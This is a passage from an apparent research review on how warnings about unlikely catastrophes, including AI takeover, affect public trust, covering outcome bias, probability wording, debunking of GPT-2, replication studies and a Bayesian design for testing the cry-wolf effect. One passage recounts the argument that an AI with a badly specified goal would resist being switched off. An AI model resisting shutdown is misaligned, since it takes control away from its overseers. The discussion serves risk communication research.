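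### Going first, and having evidence

In Study 5, people were much more willing to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so. A second warner shares the blame if nothing happens, while the first may face it alone. In Study 6, Caviola and colleagues simulated a group of experts with different estimates of a risk and showed that one expert who thinks the disaster is likely can set off a cascade of warnings.

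Such a cascade might work as follows among five experts. Each will be the first to warn only if she thinks the disaster has at least a 20% chance of happening. This threshold falls to 10% after one person has warned, 5% after two, 3% after three and 2% after four. The experts estimate the risk at 22%, 11%, 6%, 3% and 2%, so the first speaks, each of the others then meets the next threshold, and the public hears five warnings. If the first expert's estimate had been 18%, nobody would have spoken, although the group's average estimate would have been less than one percentage point lower.

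The public may therefore learn little from the number of experts who speak up. If five experts in one group speak up and none in another do, the first group can seem to agree that the danger is large and the second that it's small, even when the two groups hold almost the same opinions. Joint statements, like the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, make it easier for all experts to speak up at once. But if the public comes to see such a statement as a false alarm, it might blame hundreds of signatories. Caviola and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

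In Study 7, people were more willing to warn when they had objective evidence of the risk. Caviola and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that anyone can see in the sky. If it misses the Earth, nobody can accuse the person who pointed it out of imagining the danger. When the estimate rests on an expert's own judgement, the audience has to trust that judgement, and it reflects badly on the expert if the harm does not occur. Most arguments about AI takeover rest on this kind of judgement. A documented event such as the Hugging Face break-in is closer to the asteroid, although predicting a catastrophe from it still requires judgement.

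### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Caviola and colleagues explain it with a die. You win $10 if you roll a four and pay $1 if you roll anything else. You gain about 83 cents per roll on average (1/6 × $10 − 5/6 × $1), so you should play. But you will probably lose on any single roll, and a friend who then says you were foolish to play is showing outcome bias, because losing didn't change the odds you faced when you decided.

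A warning about an unlikely disaster is a similar bet, with a likely small loss from taking precautions and a rare large gain from averting the disaster. In Study 8, people rated a decision to warn as less justifiable if the harm did not occur than if it did. A sample of judges and lawyers did the same. That is troubling because legal experts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably given what that person knew at the time.

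Caviola and colleagues conclude that people are right to fear blame. Study 8 supports them on the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the fear is proportionate. A warner might expect trust to fall from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale when it would fall only to 4. If warners overestimate the penalty, telling them how observers actually respond might lead to more warnings without anonymity. Researchers could test whether warners overestimate it by asking one group to predict another group's ratings.

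Someone deciding whether to warn also has to weigh the likely blame against the consequences of silence. An expert who kept quiet about the virus would escape criticism in the 95% of cases where it never emerged. In the other 5%, the expert might face far worse, but only if someone found out what they had known. Silence is therefore safer for the expert's reputation, even when a warning would be much better for everyone else.

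### When harsher judgement is reasonable

Calling this pattern a bias assumes that the outcome reveals nothing about the decision. That is true of a bet on a die, because everyone knows the odds. But an audience usually can't check the odds behind a warning, and may know little about the warner. People who don't know whether she is competent can reasonably treat the absence of the predicted disaster as some evidence against her. Similarly, a surgeon's failed operation gives a patient some reason to worry if he knows nothing else about her, but much less if he knows that her previous 2,000 operations went well.

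This objection applies more strongly to trust in the warner than to the justification for the warning. If the evidence at the time supported a 5% risk, giving the warning was right whatever happened next, but the audience may still doubt the warner's estimate. Participants in Study 8 rated whether the warning was justifiable, which seems to concern the decision to warn. Some of them may have taken the absence of harm as a sign that the estimate was careless, and rated the warning lower for that reason. To rule this out, researchers could tell all participants that an independent panel had checked the evidence and agreed with the 5% estimate, and then vary only the outcome. If ratings were still lower when no harm occurred, outcome bias would be the best explanation.

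The objection also justifies only a small loss of trust when the warner gave a low probability, for the reason Katja Grace gives in defence of honest shepherds. Bayes' theorem gives the exact size of the loss. The objection is much stronger against someone who said that disaster was nearly certain.

Even an audience that judged failures reasonably could discourage warnings. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) presents a formal model in which results change what people think of an adviser's ability. Under the model's main condition, a failure hurts a highly regarded adviser more than a success helps, because the adviser has little reputation left to gain. The advisers with the best reputations, whose warnings the public would take most seriously, therefore become the most cautious. The paper includes a counterexample in which the condition fails and the relationship can reverse.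 It also models only a single decision, and cites Klein and Mylovanov (2017), who show that advisers with long careers ahead may speak truthfully because they will have many chances to prove themselves.

Long records of the kind Grace proposes in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* would also help audiences, but they conflict with anonymous warning systems because nobody can keep a record of a warner they can't identify. A permanent pseudonym would allow both a record and anonymity, although colleagues in a small field might soon guess who was using it.

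### Does stating a probability help?

In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy gives an honest estimate of the risk, and the villagers still treat him as an alarmist when no wolf appears. Woods urges readers to estimate the probability of the danger and ask whether it is high enough to justify precautions, instead of dismissing whoever raised it.

Study 9 gives a more hopeful picture than the parable. Participants judged someone who had warned of a harm that did not occur. They trusted the warner more, and blamed them less, if the warner had stated the likelihood and made clear that the harm was improbable but worth preparing for. This is a sensible response, since someone who says 5% has already told people that the harm probably won't happen. It also suggests that Study 8's participants weren't all judging by outcomes alone.

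Stating a probability protects the warner afterwards, but a low one may make the warning less credible when it is given. *Low Probability, Low Credibility* (Neto, Lewis and Caviola, 2023) presented four studies in which people found low probability estimates less believable than high ones. In the first, 389 American policymakers imagined reading a United Nations climate report and rated the credibility of two forecasts. One gave a 5% chance that global temperatures would rise by at least 6.3°F, and the other gave a 95% chance of a rise of at least 3.8°F. Both could come from the same model with the same quality of evidence, but the policymakers rated the 5% forecast 0.28 standard deviations less credible. Among 37 judges and 271 lawyers, the difference was 0.26.

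Estimates with low probabilities also influenced doctors less. Neto and colleagues asked 201 doctors to consider exercises that shorten hospital stays by 1.8 days on average. The doctors rated a 2.5% chance of saving at least 2.6 days as less credible than a 97.5% chance of saving at least 1.1 days, by 0.59 standard deviations. They also said it would encourage them less to recommend the exercises, by 0.39 standard deviations. Neto and colleagues think that people find it hard to judge whether an estimate is credible, so they judge whether the event is likely instead.

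In the last study, with 799 people recruited online, the credibility gap between high and low estimates seems to have been smaller when each forecast contained two probabilities. A 5% chance of one temperature rise might seem more credible next to a 1% chance of a larger one. Someone warning about AI could likewise try giving one probability for a serious loss of control and a lower one for extinction.

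These results are compatible with Study 9 because the comparisons differ. Study 9 compared a warner who stated the likelihood with one who didn't, after the predicted harm had not occurred. Neto and colleagues compared low numbers with high ones while the outcome was unknown. To learn whether stating a 5% likelihood weakens a warning, researchers would need to compare the same warning with and without that number before anyone knows the outcome.

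Wording also affects how people judge a prediction. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought there was less scientific agreement behind outcomes described as "unlikely" than behind outcomes described in positive terms for the same probability. They also judged the negative terms less evidence-based. According to the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), a phrase such as "there is a small chance" draws attention to why something might happen. A warner who follows Study 9 and calls a catastrophe "unlikely but worth preparing for" might therefore do better to say that there is a small chance of it. The benefit could be modest for warnings about AI extinction, because the effect weakened when the projected values went beyond what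 participants expected.

Central banks face a similar problem when they publish economic forecasts. *Anchors aweigh*, a 2026 paper from the Bank of England, describes a trade-off in which admitting uncertainty may weaken a forecast's immediate effect on expectations but protect the forecaster's credibility later. To use invented figures for an AI warning, suppose a version without a number raises concern by 0.30 points, while a version that gives a 5% chance of harm raises it by 0.20. After the harm doesn't occur, the first warner's next message raises concern by only 0.10 points, while the second warner's still raises it by 0.20. Each has then added 0.40 points in total. In this example, leaving the number out works better for someone who plans to warn only once and cares only about immediate concern, while including it works better for someone who expects to give a third warning. No experiment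 on AI has measured the real figures.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that preparing an audience for error works. *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* found that changes in official advice damaged trust, and that telling people beforehand to expect changes offset the damage. A failed prediction is different, because officials who revise their advice can say they learned something, whereas an AI researcher whose predicted catastrophe hasn't happened usually has nothing new to report.

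Weather research addresses the cry-wolf question more directly because it covers how people act on warnings as well as what they think of the warner. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and a colleague found people were more likely to trust and comply with snow and ice warnings that gave a probability. However, the public sees enough weather forecasts to learn that a 30% chance of snow means snow about three times in ten, and it can't learn from repeated experience what an AI researcher's 5% chance of extinction means.

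### From blame to the next warning

None of the ten studies by Caviola and colleagues appears to have shown participants a second warning after the first had failed, so they don't measure the cry-wolf effect. Study 9 comes closest because it measured trust in a warner whose prediction had not come true, but people may trust someone less and still act on that person's next warning.

A new warning might come from someone else, or with evidence that the audience can check. People can also distrust a warner and still fear the danger, as Quinnipiac found when it asked about the leaders of AI companies. But blame could do more harm than the trust ratings suggest if people who feel that one warner wasted their money get tired of the whole subject.

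Another difficulty is that the warnings about the virus and the storm had deadlines. After three months without a storm, everyone can agree that the warning didn't come true. Warnings about AI takeover seldom include a date, so people have to decide when to stop waiting. One person might already count the warnings of 2023 as failures, while another thinks it is too early to say. An experimenter who tells respondents that the predicted harm "did not occur" removes this disagreement, and may produce a clearer loss of trust than real events would.

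Fear of blame could also lead people to keep quiet about real risks, as Grace argues, even if audiences remain just as willing to listen. It might usefully discourage warnings based on flimsy evidence, but the studies suggest that it would most discourage warnings about improbable catastrophes, including well-founded ones. A survey experiment on the public would miss this effect because it measures how people react to warnings, not whether potential warners speak up.

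## Messages that debunk or retract an earlier warning

In Caviola and colleagues' experiments, participants learned only that a predicted harm had not occurred. Outside an experiment, people usually hear that a warning was wrong from a journalist, a rival company or another researcher, who also explains why nobody should have believed it. A debunking message gives this kind of explanation, while in a retraction, whoever issued the warning withdraws it.

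### What debunking messages argue

Some critics say that warnings oversell what AI can do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several of these arguments from the press. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that he was sceptical of speculative and futuristic predictions about AI's capabilities. In April 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* that the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

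Swoboda and colleagues give the argument that such critics have to answer. People can't say exactly what they want, as King Midas found when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. An AI pursuing a badly specified goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. This is a better reply to Mitchell than to Clegg, since it describes what a very capable system would do and leaves open whether anyone will build one soon. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better reply to Clegg, at least about hacking.

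Other critics attack the way researchers obtained their evidence. In early 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey of his profession. He objected that the questions didn't describe how human extinction would happen, what the hypothetical AI could do or when it would exist. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the question was vague. Sceptics object similarly to tests of AI systems in which the testers had removed the safeguards.

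A third accusation is that people who give warnings profit from them. In June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said that people who invest heavily in AI companies present AI as an existential threat to divert attention, and she questioned the credibility of anyone who switches from praising the technology to warning about it. The philosopher David Thorstad added in 2024 that companies use such talk to look responsible while they neglect the harms they already cause.

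Swoboda and colleagues reply that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but nobody has shown that the warnings caused it. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside the executives. Uuk has a stake in the debate too, because he works for the Future of Life Institute. The reply is fair about investment, but a listener can still reasonably discount a warning from an executive who might gain by it, even if no gain follows.

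Real debunking messages often make several accusations at once. In April 2023 Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* attacked a YouTube video about catastrophic AI risk that the campaigner Tristan Harris had promoted. It opens by accusing the video's creators of hype, deception and scare tactics, under a joking label about nonsense "for profit". An experimenter could show people that post and learn how a realistic attack affects them, but not which accusation caused the effect.

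### GPT-2 as an alleged false alarm

Critics who say that past alarms came to nothing usually mention GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only a small version, because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

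The GPT-2 episode can be read as a false alarm in which OpenAI called its model dangerous, enjoyed the attention, and released it nine months later without any obvious flood of disinformation. The Straits Times column that cited GPT-2 against Anthropic's warning about Mythos takes this view.

Defenders of OpenAI answer that it never predicted a disaster. It said misuse was possible, described the staged release as an experiment in responsible disclosure, and used the delay to look for misuse with outside researchers. When it found little, it published the model. A cautious company that was unsure of the danger and wanted to find out would do the same.

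I think the critics are right that GPT-2 did little harm, and the defenders are mostly right that OpenAI's decision to delay the full release was reasonable. Precautions can't explain why so little happened, because the full model has been available to anyone since November 2019, unlike Mythos, which Anthropic kept restricted. But OpenAI waited nine months, looked for harm and then changed course, so it treated its own warning as a question to investigate. Newspapers called the model "too dangerous to release", which makes the warning sound much more confident than it was.

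OpenAI's defenders can also say that the worry was about language models in general, and that people have since used better ones to produce propaganda and spam. This is true but convenient, because almost any early warning about a model comes true if its defenders can wait for a more powerful successor.

The two readings would suit an experiment because both can be written without stating anything false. One group could read only that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as dangerous and later released it without incident. A second group could read the same account along with what OpenAI had claimed. If only the short version reduced trust, much of the loss of trust would come from what the critics leave out.

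### The missing experiment on AI

Searches of preprints and the web turned up no randomised study that shows people a debunking message about AI risk and then measures their concern about AI or their trust in AI researchers. The searches were limited, so such a study may exist.

The closest evidence comes from the first round of the AI Impacts poll, in which people who saw counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Those who lowered them often said they found the original argument fairly compelling, which suggests that criticism can outweigh a warning that readers respect. But that round had no randomised comparison, and its counterarguments disputed an argument without discrediting an earlier warning or its author.

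*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes a study of messages that present language models in different ways, including as nothing more than engineered machines. The machine message resembles the claim that AI's abilities are oversold. It changed how much people trusted the models' output and how they felt about the models, but not what mental capacities they thought the models had. A debunking message might similarly change people's feelings about AI without changing what they think it could do. However, the machine message did not mention any warning, so it gave people no reason to think less of someone who had issued one.

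Several experiments, including Hoes and Gilardi's, have a group that reads about AI's benefits, but that group is not a substitute for one that reads a debunking or retraction of an earlier warning. Good news about AI gives people no reason to distrust those who warn about it. A person can learn that AI may help doctors find tumours and still fully believe a warning that it could escape control.

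Suppose that headlines about benefits and a debunking article each lower concern by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, so the two groups of readers are equally concerned. Both groups then read a new warning that would normally raise concern by 0.25 points. It might have its full effect on people who read about benefits, since they have no reason to doubt it, but raise concern by only 0.10 points among people who have just read that such warnings are marketing.

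### Reversed projections in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists had to make projections in public and revise them within weeks. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They varied who talked about the uncertainty in COVID-19 research and what the speaker said about it, then measured trust in science and support for science-based policies.

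Playing down uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but when projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink and trust in science could even fall. Emphasising uncertainty also eroded trust in some contexts, so neither approach was completely safe. The possible loss of trust extended beyond the team behind the projection to science in general, which makes this some of the best evidence that one failure can affect opinion of a wider group. But Kreps and Kriner say only that reversals "may" have this effect, so it would be wrong to expect a large one.

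They also found that criticism from Democratic politicians undermined trust more than criticism from Republicans. In 2020 Democrats were generally more willing to defend the scientists, so their criticism may have seemed more persuasive. If that explanation is right, a safety researcher who criticises a colleague's misalignment demonstration could undermine trust more than a politician who has always opposed AI regulation.

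Pandemic projections had numbers and dates, so people could see when they changed, but most warnings about AI takeover have neither. The result is more likely to apply to a forecaster who says that dangerous AI will arrive by 2027 and then moves the date to 2032. Even then, it would apply only if respondents saw the new date as a failure, and some might instead see it as evidence that the forecaster is paying attention.

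*When evidence changes*, another pandemic experiment, tested whether admitting uncertainty helps a speaker keep people's trust. Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a fictitious statement from a public health authority saying that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions acknowledged uncertainty. Participants then learned that the evidence had changed, and the authority kept more of their trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Charlotte Dries concluded, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), that explaining uncertainty does not erode trust and helps maintain it when the evidence changes.

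This experiment measured trust in a single source, an authority that had wrongly reassured people about a real danger rather than raising a false alarm. The AI equivalent is a company that calls its system safe shortly before an incident. People may resent false reassurance more than a false alarm, since the reassurance could have got them hurt. The experiment therefore supports admitting uncertainty in AI warnings, but its estimate of the benefit may not apply to them.

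Admitting uncertainty also seems to have little effect on trust in the source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026), Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies found none. This result is compatible with Neto and colleagues' finding that people doubt low probabilities, because a listener can think a speaker honest and still find a 5% forecast hard to believe.

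### Failed replications and trust in psychology

Psychology offers a closer parallel to a discredited body of research. In a project published in 2015, researchers repeated 100 psychological studies and got the original result in only about a third to a half of them. *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) reports five online studies of how this news affects trust. Wingen first published these studies with Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich in 2020.

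In Study 1, 271 participants read about the project and guessed how many of the 100 findings had held up. The average guess was 61, and people who guessed higher also trusted psychology more (a correlation of 0.33). In Study 2, Wingen told 269 new participants that researchers had replicated 39, 61 or 83 of the studies. These numbers were the average guess from Study 1 and one standard deviation below and above it. Participants then rated five statements, such as "I trust the psychological science community to do what is right", from 1 to 7.

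The table shows the average ratings in this experiment and in the three that followed.

| Study | What participants read | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 of 100 studies replicated | 4.63 |
| 2 | 61 replicated | 4.94 |
| 2 | 83 replicated | 5.26 |
| 3 | 39 replicated | 4.66 |
| 3 | 39 replicated, but psychology has become more open | 4.80 |
| 3 | 83 replicated | 5.27 |
| 4 | 39 replicated | 4.76 |
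| 4 | 39 replicated, because of hidden differences between experiments | 4.80 |
| 4 | 39 replicated, because of bad research practices | 4.45 |
| 5 | 39 replicated | 4.35 |
| 5 | 39 replicated, then 41 after reforms | 4.32 |
| 5 | 39 replicated, then 83 after reforms | 4.54 |

In Study 2, people who read about 39 successes trusted psychology 0.63 points less than those who read about 83, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Study 3 found almost the same gap. This comparison exaggerates the harm because 83 was more than most people expected. People who read about 61 successes, the number they would have guessed anyway, scored 4.94. Those who read about 39 scored only 0.31 points lower than this group, and that difference was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.07).

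The same care would matter in an AI study. If one group reads that three of a researcher's ten warnings came true and another reads that nine did, the difference in their responses combines the penalty for a bad record with the reward for a good one. A third group that reads nothing about the record would let researchers measure the two separately.

### Attempts to repair the damage

Studies 3 to 5 tested ways to restore the lost trust. In Study 3, some participants also read that psychologists now register their plans in advance and share their data and materials. Their trust was 0.14 points higher than that of people who read only the bad news, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.24 to 0.52. Reading about the reforms could have had no effect or closed most of the 0.61-point gap.

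Study 4 compared two explanations. The innocent one, that small unnoticed differences between people and procedures can change a result, left trust almost the same as no explanation did. The other was that researchers chase spectacular findings and leave dull ones unpublished. Trust was 0.35 points lower among people who read this explanation than among those who read the innocent one. Similarly, safety researchers who retract a warning may lose further trust if they say they exaggerated, while an innocent explanation may just fail to help.

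In Study 5, some participants read that the reforms had worked and that a new project had replicated 83 of 100 recent studies. (Wingen invented this project.) Their trust was 0.19 points higher than that of people who read only about the original 39 successes, again not a significant difference. Their trust was also well below that of people in Studies 2 and 3 who had read about 83 successes from the start. Comparing separate studies is risky, though, because people who read the same bad news averaged 4.35 in Study 5 and 4.76 in Study 4.

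Wingen does not claim that the damage is permanent. Each group had only about 90 to 100 people, and a researcher would need about 1,300 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a repair as small as the one in Study 3. His participants also read very short texts. He cites a study in which students' attitudes to psychology stayed relatively stable after an hour-long lecture on the replication crisis.

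A later experiment, *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science*, tested whether the short texts were the problem. Its 390 participants watched either a video about failed replications or one that also covered the reforms. Those who learned about the reforms trusted researchers and current findings more, but trusted past findings less. The lower trust in past findings makes sense, because explaining why the new methods are better also means explaining what was wrong with the old ones.

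This would be a favorable trade-off for someone warning about AI. A researcher whose early demonstration was discredited could explain how the new tests differ and let people dismiss the old one. But the experiment compared two groups who had both heard about the crisis, so it can't show whether the reforms restored trust to its original level. Participants also had to watch a video, and few people will choose to watch one about improvements in AI testing.

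### How far distrust spreads

Mede et al. summarise two other experiments on psychology. Hendriks and colleagues (2020) found that when a study failed to replicate, people considered it less credible and its authors less trustworthy. Anvari and Lakens (2018) found that learning about psychology's low reproducibility reduced people's trust in the field's past research. The experiments on failed replications and changed evidence measured trust in different things.

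| Experiment | What went wrong | What lost trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hendriks and colleagues | One study failed to replicate | The study and its authors |
| Anvari and Lakens | Many studies in psychology failed | Past research in psychology |
| Wingen | Many studies in psychology failed | The community of psychologists |
| Dries and colleagues | An authority's statement proved wrong | The authority |
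| Kreps and Kriner | Scientists reversed projections | Science, in some cases |

In the psychology experiments, the loss of trust matched the scope of the failure people read about. Participants who lost trust in psychologists as a group had read about a whole field's record, not one bad study. Only Kreps and Kriner's result suggests that a narrower failure can damage trust more widely. In the AI debate, the GPT-2 story on its own might therefore mainly hurt trust in OpenAI. Jones's list of failed predictions by various "Tech Bros" seems more likely to reduce trust in a researcher who made none of them.

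The findings on psychology apply to AI only if the public sees the people who warn about it as a single community. Psychologists share a profession, whereas warnings about AI come from executives, professors, campaigners and employees who have resigned. The effect also depends on how much trust people have to begin with. Trust in psychologists started high, with averages near 5 out of 7, while most Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. University researchers probably have more trust to lose than those leaders do.

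Critics may be able to weaken a warning without showing that it was false. Wingen cites Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), who found that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. But some criticisms fail because the audience doesn't understand them. In another chapter of Wingen's dissertation, people trusted findings in preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) less than findings in reviewed journals, but only after reading a short explanation of the difference. Researchers often publish misalignment demonstrations as preprints or company reports, and calling one "just a preprint" may do little to reduce trust in it unless the critic explains what peer review is.

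None of these experiments shows how belief in the danger itself would change. Kreps and Kriner come closest because they measured support for policy as well as trust. People who lose trust in psychologists will probably believe fewer psychological findings and change little else, but people who lose trust in an AI company might either dismiss its warnings or fear its technology more.

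## What a direct test of the cry-wolf effect must isolate

People who learn that a warning about AI was wrong may worry less about AI because they no longer believe its claims. They may also respond less to the next warning, and only that weaker response is a cry-wolf effect. The experiments on retractions and failed replications measured trust or policy support after participants learned of the retraction or failed replication, but they did not then present a new warning, so they don't show whether participants would have taken one seriously.

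### The difference between two differences

To measure the effect, a researcher needs four groups. Two groups learn that an earlier warning was discredited, and two read a comparison history, such as the same warning with nothing said against it. One group in each pair then reads a new warning and the other doesn't. The cry-wolf effect is

A direct test of the cry-wolf effect must isolate how a discredited warning changes the effect of a new warning on concern. The new warning's effect is the level of concern with it minus the level without it. The test must measure this effect both after a discredited warning and after the comparison history, then subtract the second result from the first.

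Each bracket is a warning response, and a negative total means that the discredited warning weakened that response. The hypothetical averages below use the five-point concern scale.

| History | No new warning | New warning | Warning response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3.05 | 3.26 | 0.21 |
| Earlier warning discredited | 2.90 | 3.01 | 0.11 |

The effect is 0.11 − 0.21 = −0.10, so the discredited warning removed about half of the new warning's influence. A researcher who left out the two groups that read no new warning would compare only 3.01 with 3.26 and might report a cry-wolf effect of −0.25 points. But 0.15 points of that gap existed without the new warning.

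If the last group had averaged 3.11, its members would still be less worried than the comparison group, but the new warning would have raised their concern by the full 0.21 points. We would want people to respond this way, giving up an opinion based on a bad warning while staying open to a better one.

False alarms can also make people less willing to act on a warning without making them less afraid. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a siren that warns residents if the dam upstream fails sounded eight false alarms in four years. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident named Collienne Becker says that another alarm would probably still give her a rush of panic, but that she would wait to find out whether it was real. The director of the town's senior centre, by contrast, concluded that the false alarm had left her organisation better prepared. A survey that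 asked only how worried Becker was would miss the change in how she would respond, so a test on AI should measure what people would support or do as well as how worried they are.

### Why researchers must assign the history

Comparing people who happen to have heard many false alarms with people who have heard few is easier than running an experiment, but the two groups differ in other ways. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. According to Nautilus, a 2019 study surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-east of the country and found that residents of areas with many false alarms still sheltered at among the highest rates. False alarms may do little harm, but those areas probably also have many tornadoes, and someone who has seen a tornado has a good reason to shelter. Residents were also very bad at estimating how often their local alarms were false,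 so some people in areas with many false alarms may not have known it.

Another study linked high regional rates of false alarms to more deaths and injuries, but it has the same weakness because regions also differ in housing and storm strength. Opinions about AI raise a similar problem, since people who already distrusted AI companies are probably more likely to remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. Randomly assigning participants to a warning history solves this problem.

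### What a reasonable listener would do

Suppose a listener thinks any danger she hears about has a 10% chance of being real. She also thinks the source of the warnings is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful source warns 90% of the time when a danger is real and 20% when it isn't. An alarmist source warns 90% of the time in both cases.

When the danger isn't real, she expects a warning 55% of the time, the average of 20% and 90%. A first warning should raise her belief in the danger from 10% to 15.4% (0.10 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.55)).

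Then she learns that the danger wasn't real. A careful source had a 20% chance of giving this false alarm and an alarmist had a 90% chance, so the probability that her source is careful falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.20 ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90), or 18%. She now expects the source to warn of an unreal danger 77% of the time (0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.90). If it warns of a second, unrelated danger, her belief that this danger is real should rise from 10% to only 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.77), or 11.5%.

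Her warning response has dropped from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5, a cry-wolf effect of −3.9 points, without any mistake on her part. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with game theory. In its model, an authority sees an imperfect signal of danger and decides whether to order an evacuation, and a rational evacuee decides whether to obey. If the authority wants people to leave even when the signal is weak, but the evacuee would leave only for a strong one, she obeys some orders and ignores others. She can do this without having lived through a false alarm, because she knows how readily the authority gives orders. In the model, better detection fixes the problem, and so does making orders more expensive for the authority to give, though that is wasteful.

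### The choice of comparison

The size of a cry-wolf effect depends on which history researchers compare the false alarm with. The table applies the same assumptions to five histories.

| What the listener knows about the source | Chance it is careful | Belief after the new warning | Warning response (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 15.4% | 5.4 |
| It warned of a danger that proved real | 50% | 15.4% | 5.4 |
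| It warned of a danger and nobody knows the outcome yet | 23% | 11.9% | 1.9 |
| It warned of a danger that proved unreal | 18% | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| It stayed silent about a danger that proved unreal | 89% | 26.5% | 16.5 |

The loss from the false alarm is 3.9 points when the comparison is a source the listener knows nothing about, but only about half a point when it is a source whose earlier warning is still unresolved. Most of the loss comes from giving the warning at all, because alarmists warn more often, so any warning makes the listener more likely to think the source is an alarmist. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) discusses the same pattern in testimony, where a witness who reports something improbable can lose credibility by reporting it and still give good evidence that it happened. Here the first warning lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that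 the source is careful from 50% to 23%, while raising her belief in the danger from 10% to 15.4%.

The source gains the most credibility when it stays silent about a danger that turns out not to be real, because an alarmist would rarely have stayed silent. A correct warning does not change its credibility in this example, because both types of source warn equally often when a danger is real.

The right comparison depends on the question. A safety researcher deciding whether to publish an ambiguous result wants to know how a failed warning compares with silence. To test whether *discrediting* a warning damages later ones, researchers need a comparison group that read the same earlier warning but nothing against it. A comparison with a source whose warning came true would also include any credit that people give for being right.

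Percentage points can mislead even with the right comparison. Suppose the debunking halves the listener's belief in AI dangers, from 10% to 5%, but leaves her opinion of the source alone. The next warning then raises her belief from 5% to 7.9%, a gain of 2.9 points instead of 5.4, although she trusts the source as much as before. Researchers can use odds to distinguish this from a loss of trust. A warning from a source she knows nothing about multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90 ÷ 0.55 = 1.64, whether she starts at 10% or 5%, but by only 0.90 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.16, if a false alarm has lowered her trust in the source. This check requires at least one answer given as a probability, so it can't be made with only a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" concerned.

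### Justified and excessive discounting

In the example, a listener who ends at 11.5% after the second warning has discounted it by the right amount. One who stays at 10% has discounted it too much, and one who goes to 15.4% has not adjusted for the false alarm. All three might describe themselves as sceptical. A negative difference of differences therefore shows that people discount the new warning, but not that they are wrong to do so.

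In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, participants received weather forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. This is a cry-wolf effect, but it may have been sensible, because a forecast that is often wrong is less useful. Participants whose forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons spent more whether or not they got a warning, because they had stopped trusting the reassuring forecasts.

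Researchers could separate the two by asking respondents how often they think the source would warn if a danger were real and if it weren't, then using Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each respondent's beliefs should have changed. But people who can't estimate how often their own tornado siren is wrong will probably struggle to answer these questions about AI researchers. Averaging across many respondents may still reveal a large overreaction.

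Researchers could also change the new warning so that the source's record matters less. If the new warning reports an event as well documented as the break-in at Hugging Face, a large discount for an old mistake would be hard to defend. Or the new warning could come from someone who had no part in the first. McGrew notes that agreement between independent witnesses can restore credibility that each lost by reporting something improbable. But a listener might reasonably discount the new source somewhat if she thinks both warners rely on the same methods or copy each other.

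Policy support needs a separate standard, because people may have good reason to lower their estimate of a risk without changing their minds about precautions. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a $100 loss is worth taking whether the probability of that loss is 15.4% or 11.5%. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing heart attacks, while courts accept some false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent. Someone who treats AI warnings like chest pains should tolerate many false alarms before withdrawing support, but someone who thinks regulation does great damage could reasonably withdraw it sooner. Researchers therefore can't call a fall in support irrational without knowing how respondents weigh false positives against false negatives.

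### When a stated 5% risk doesn't occur

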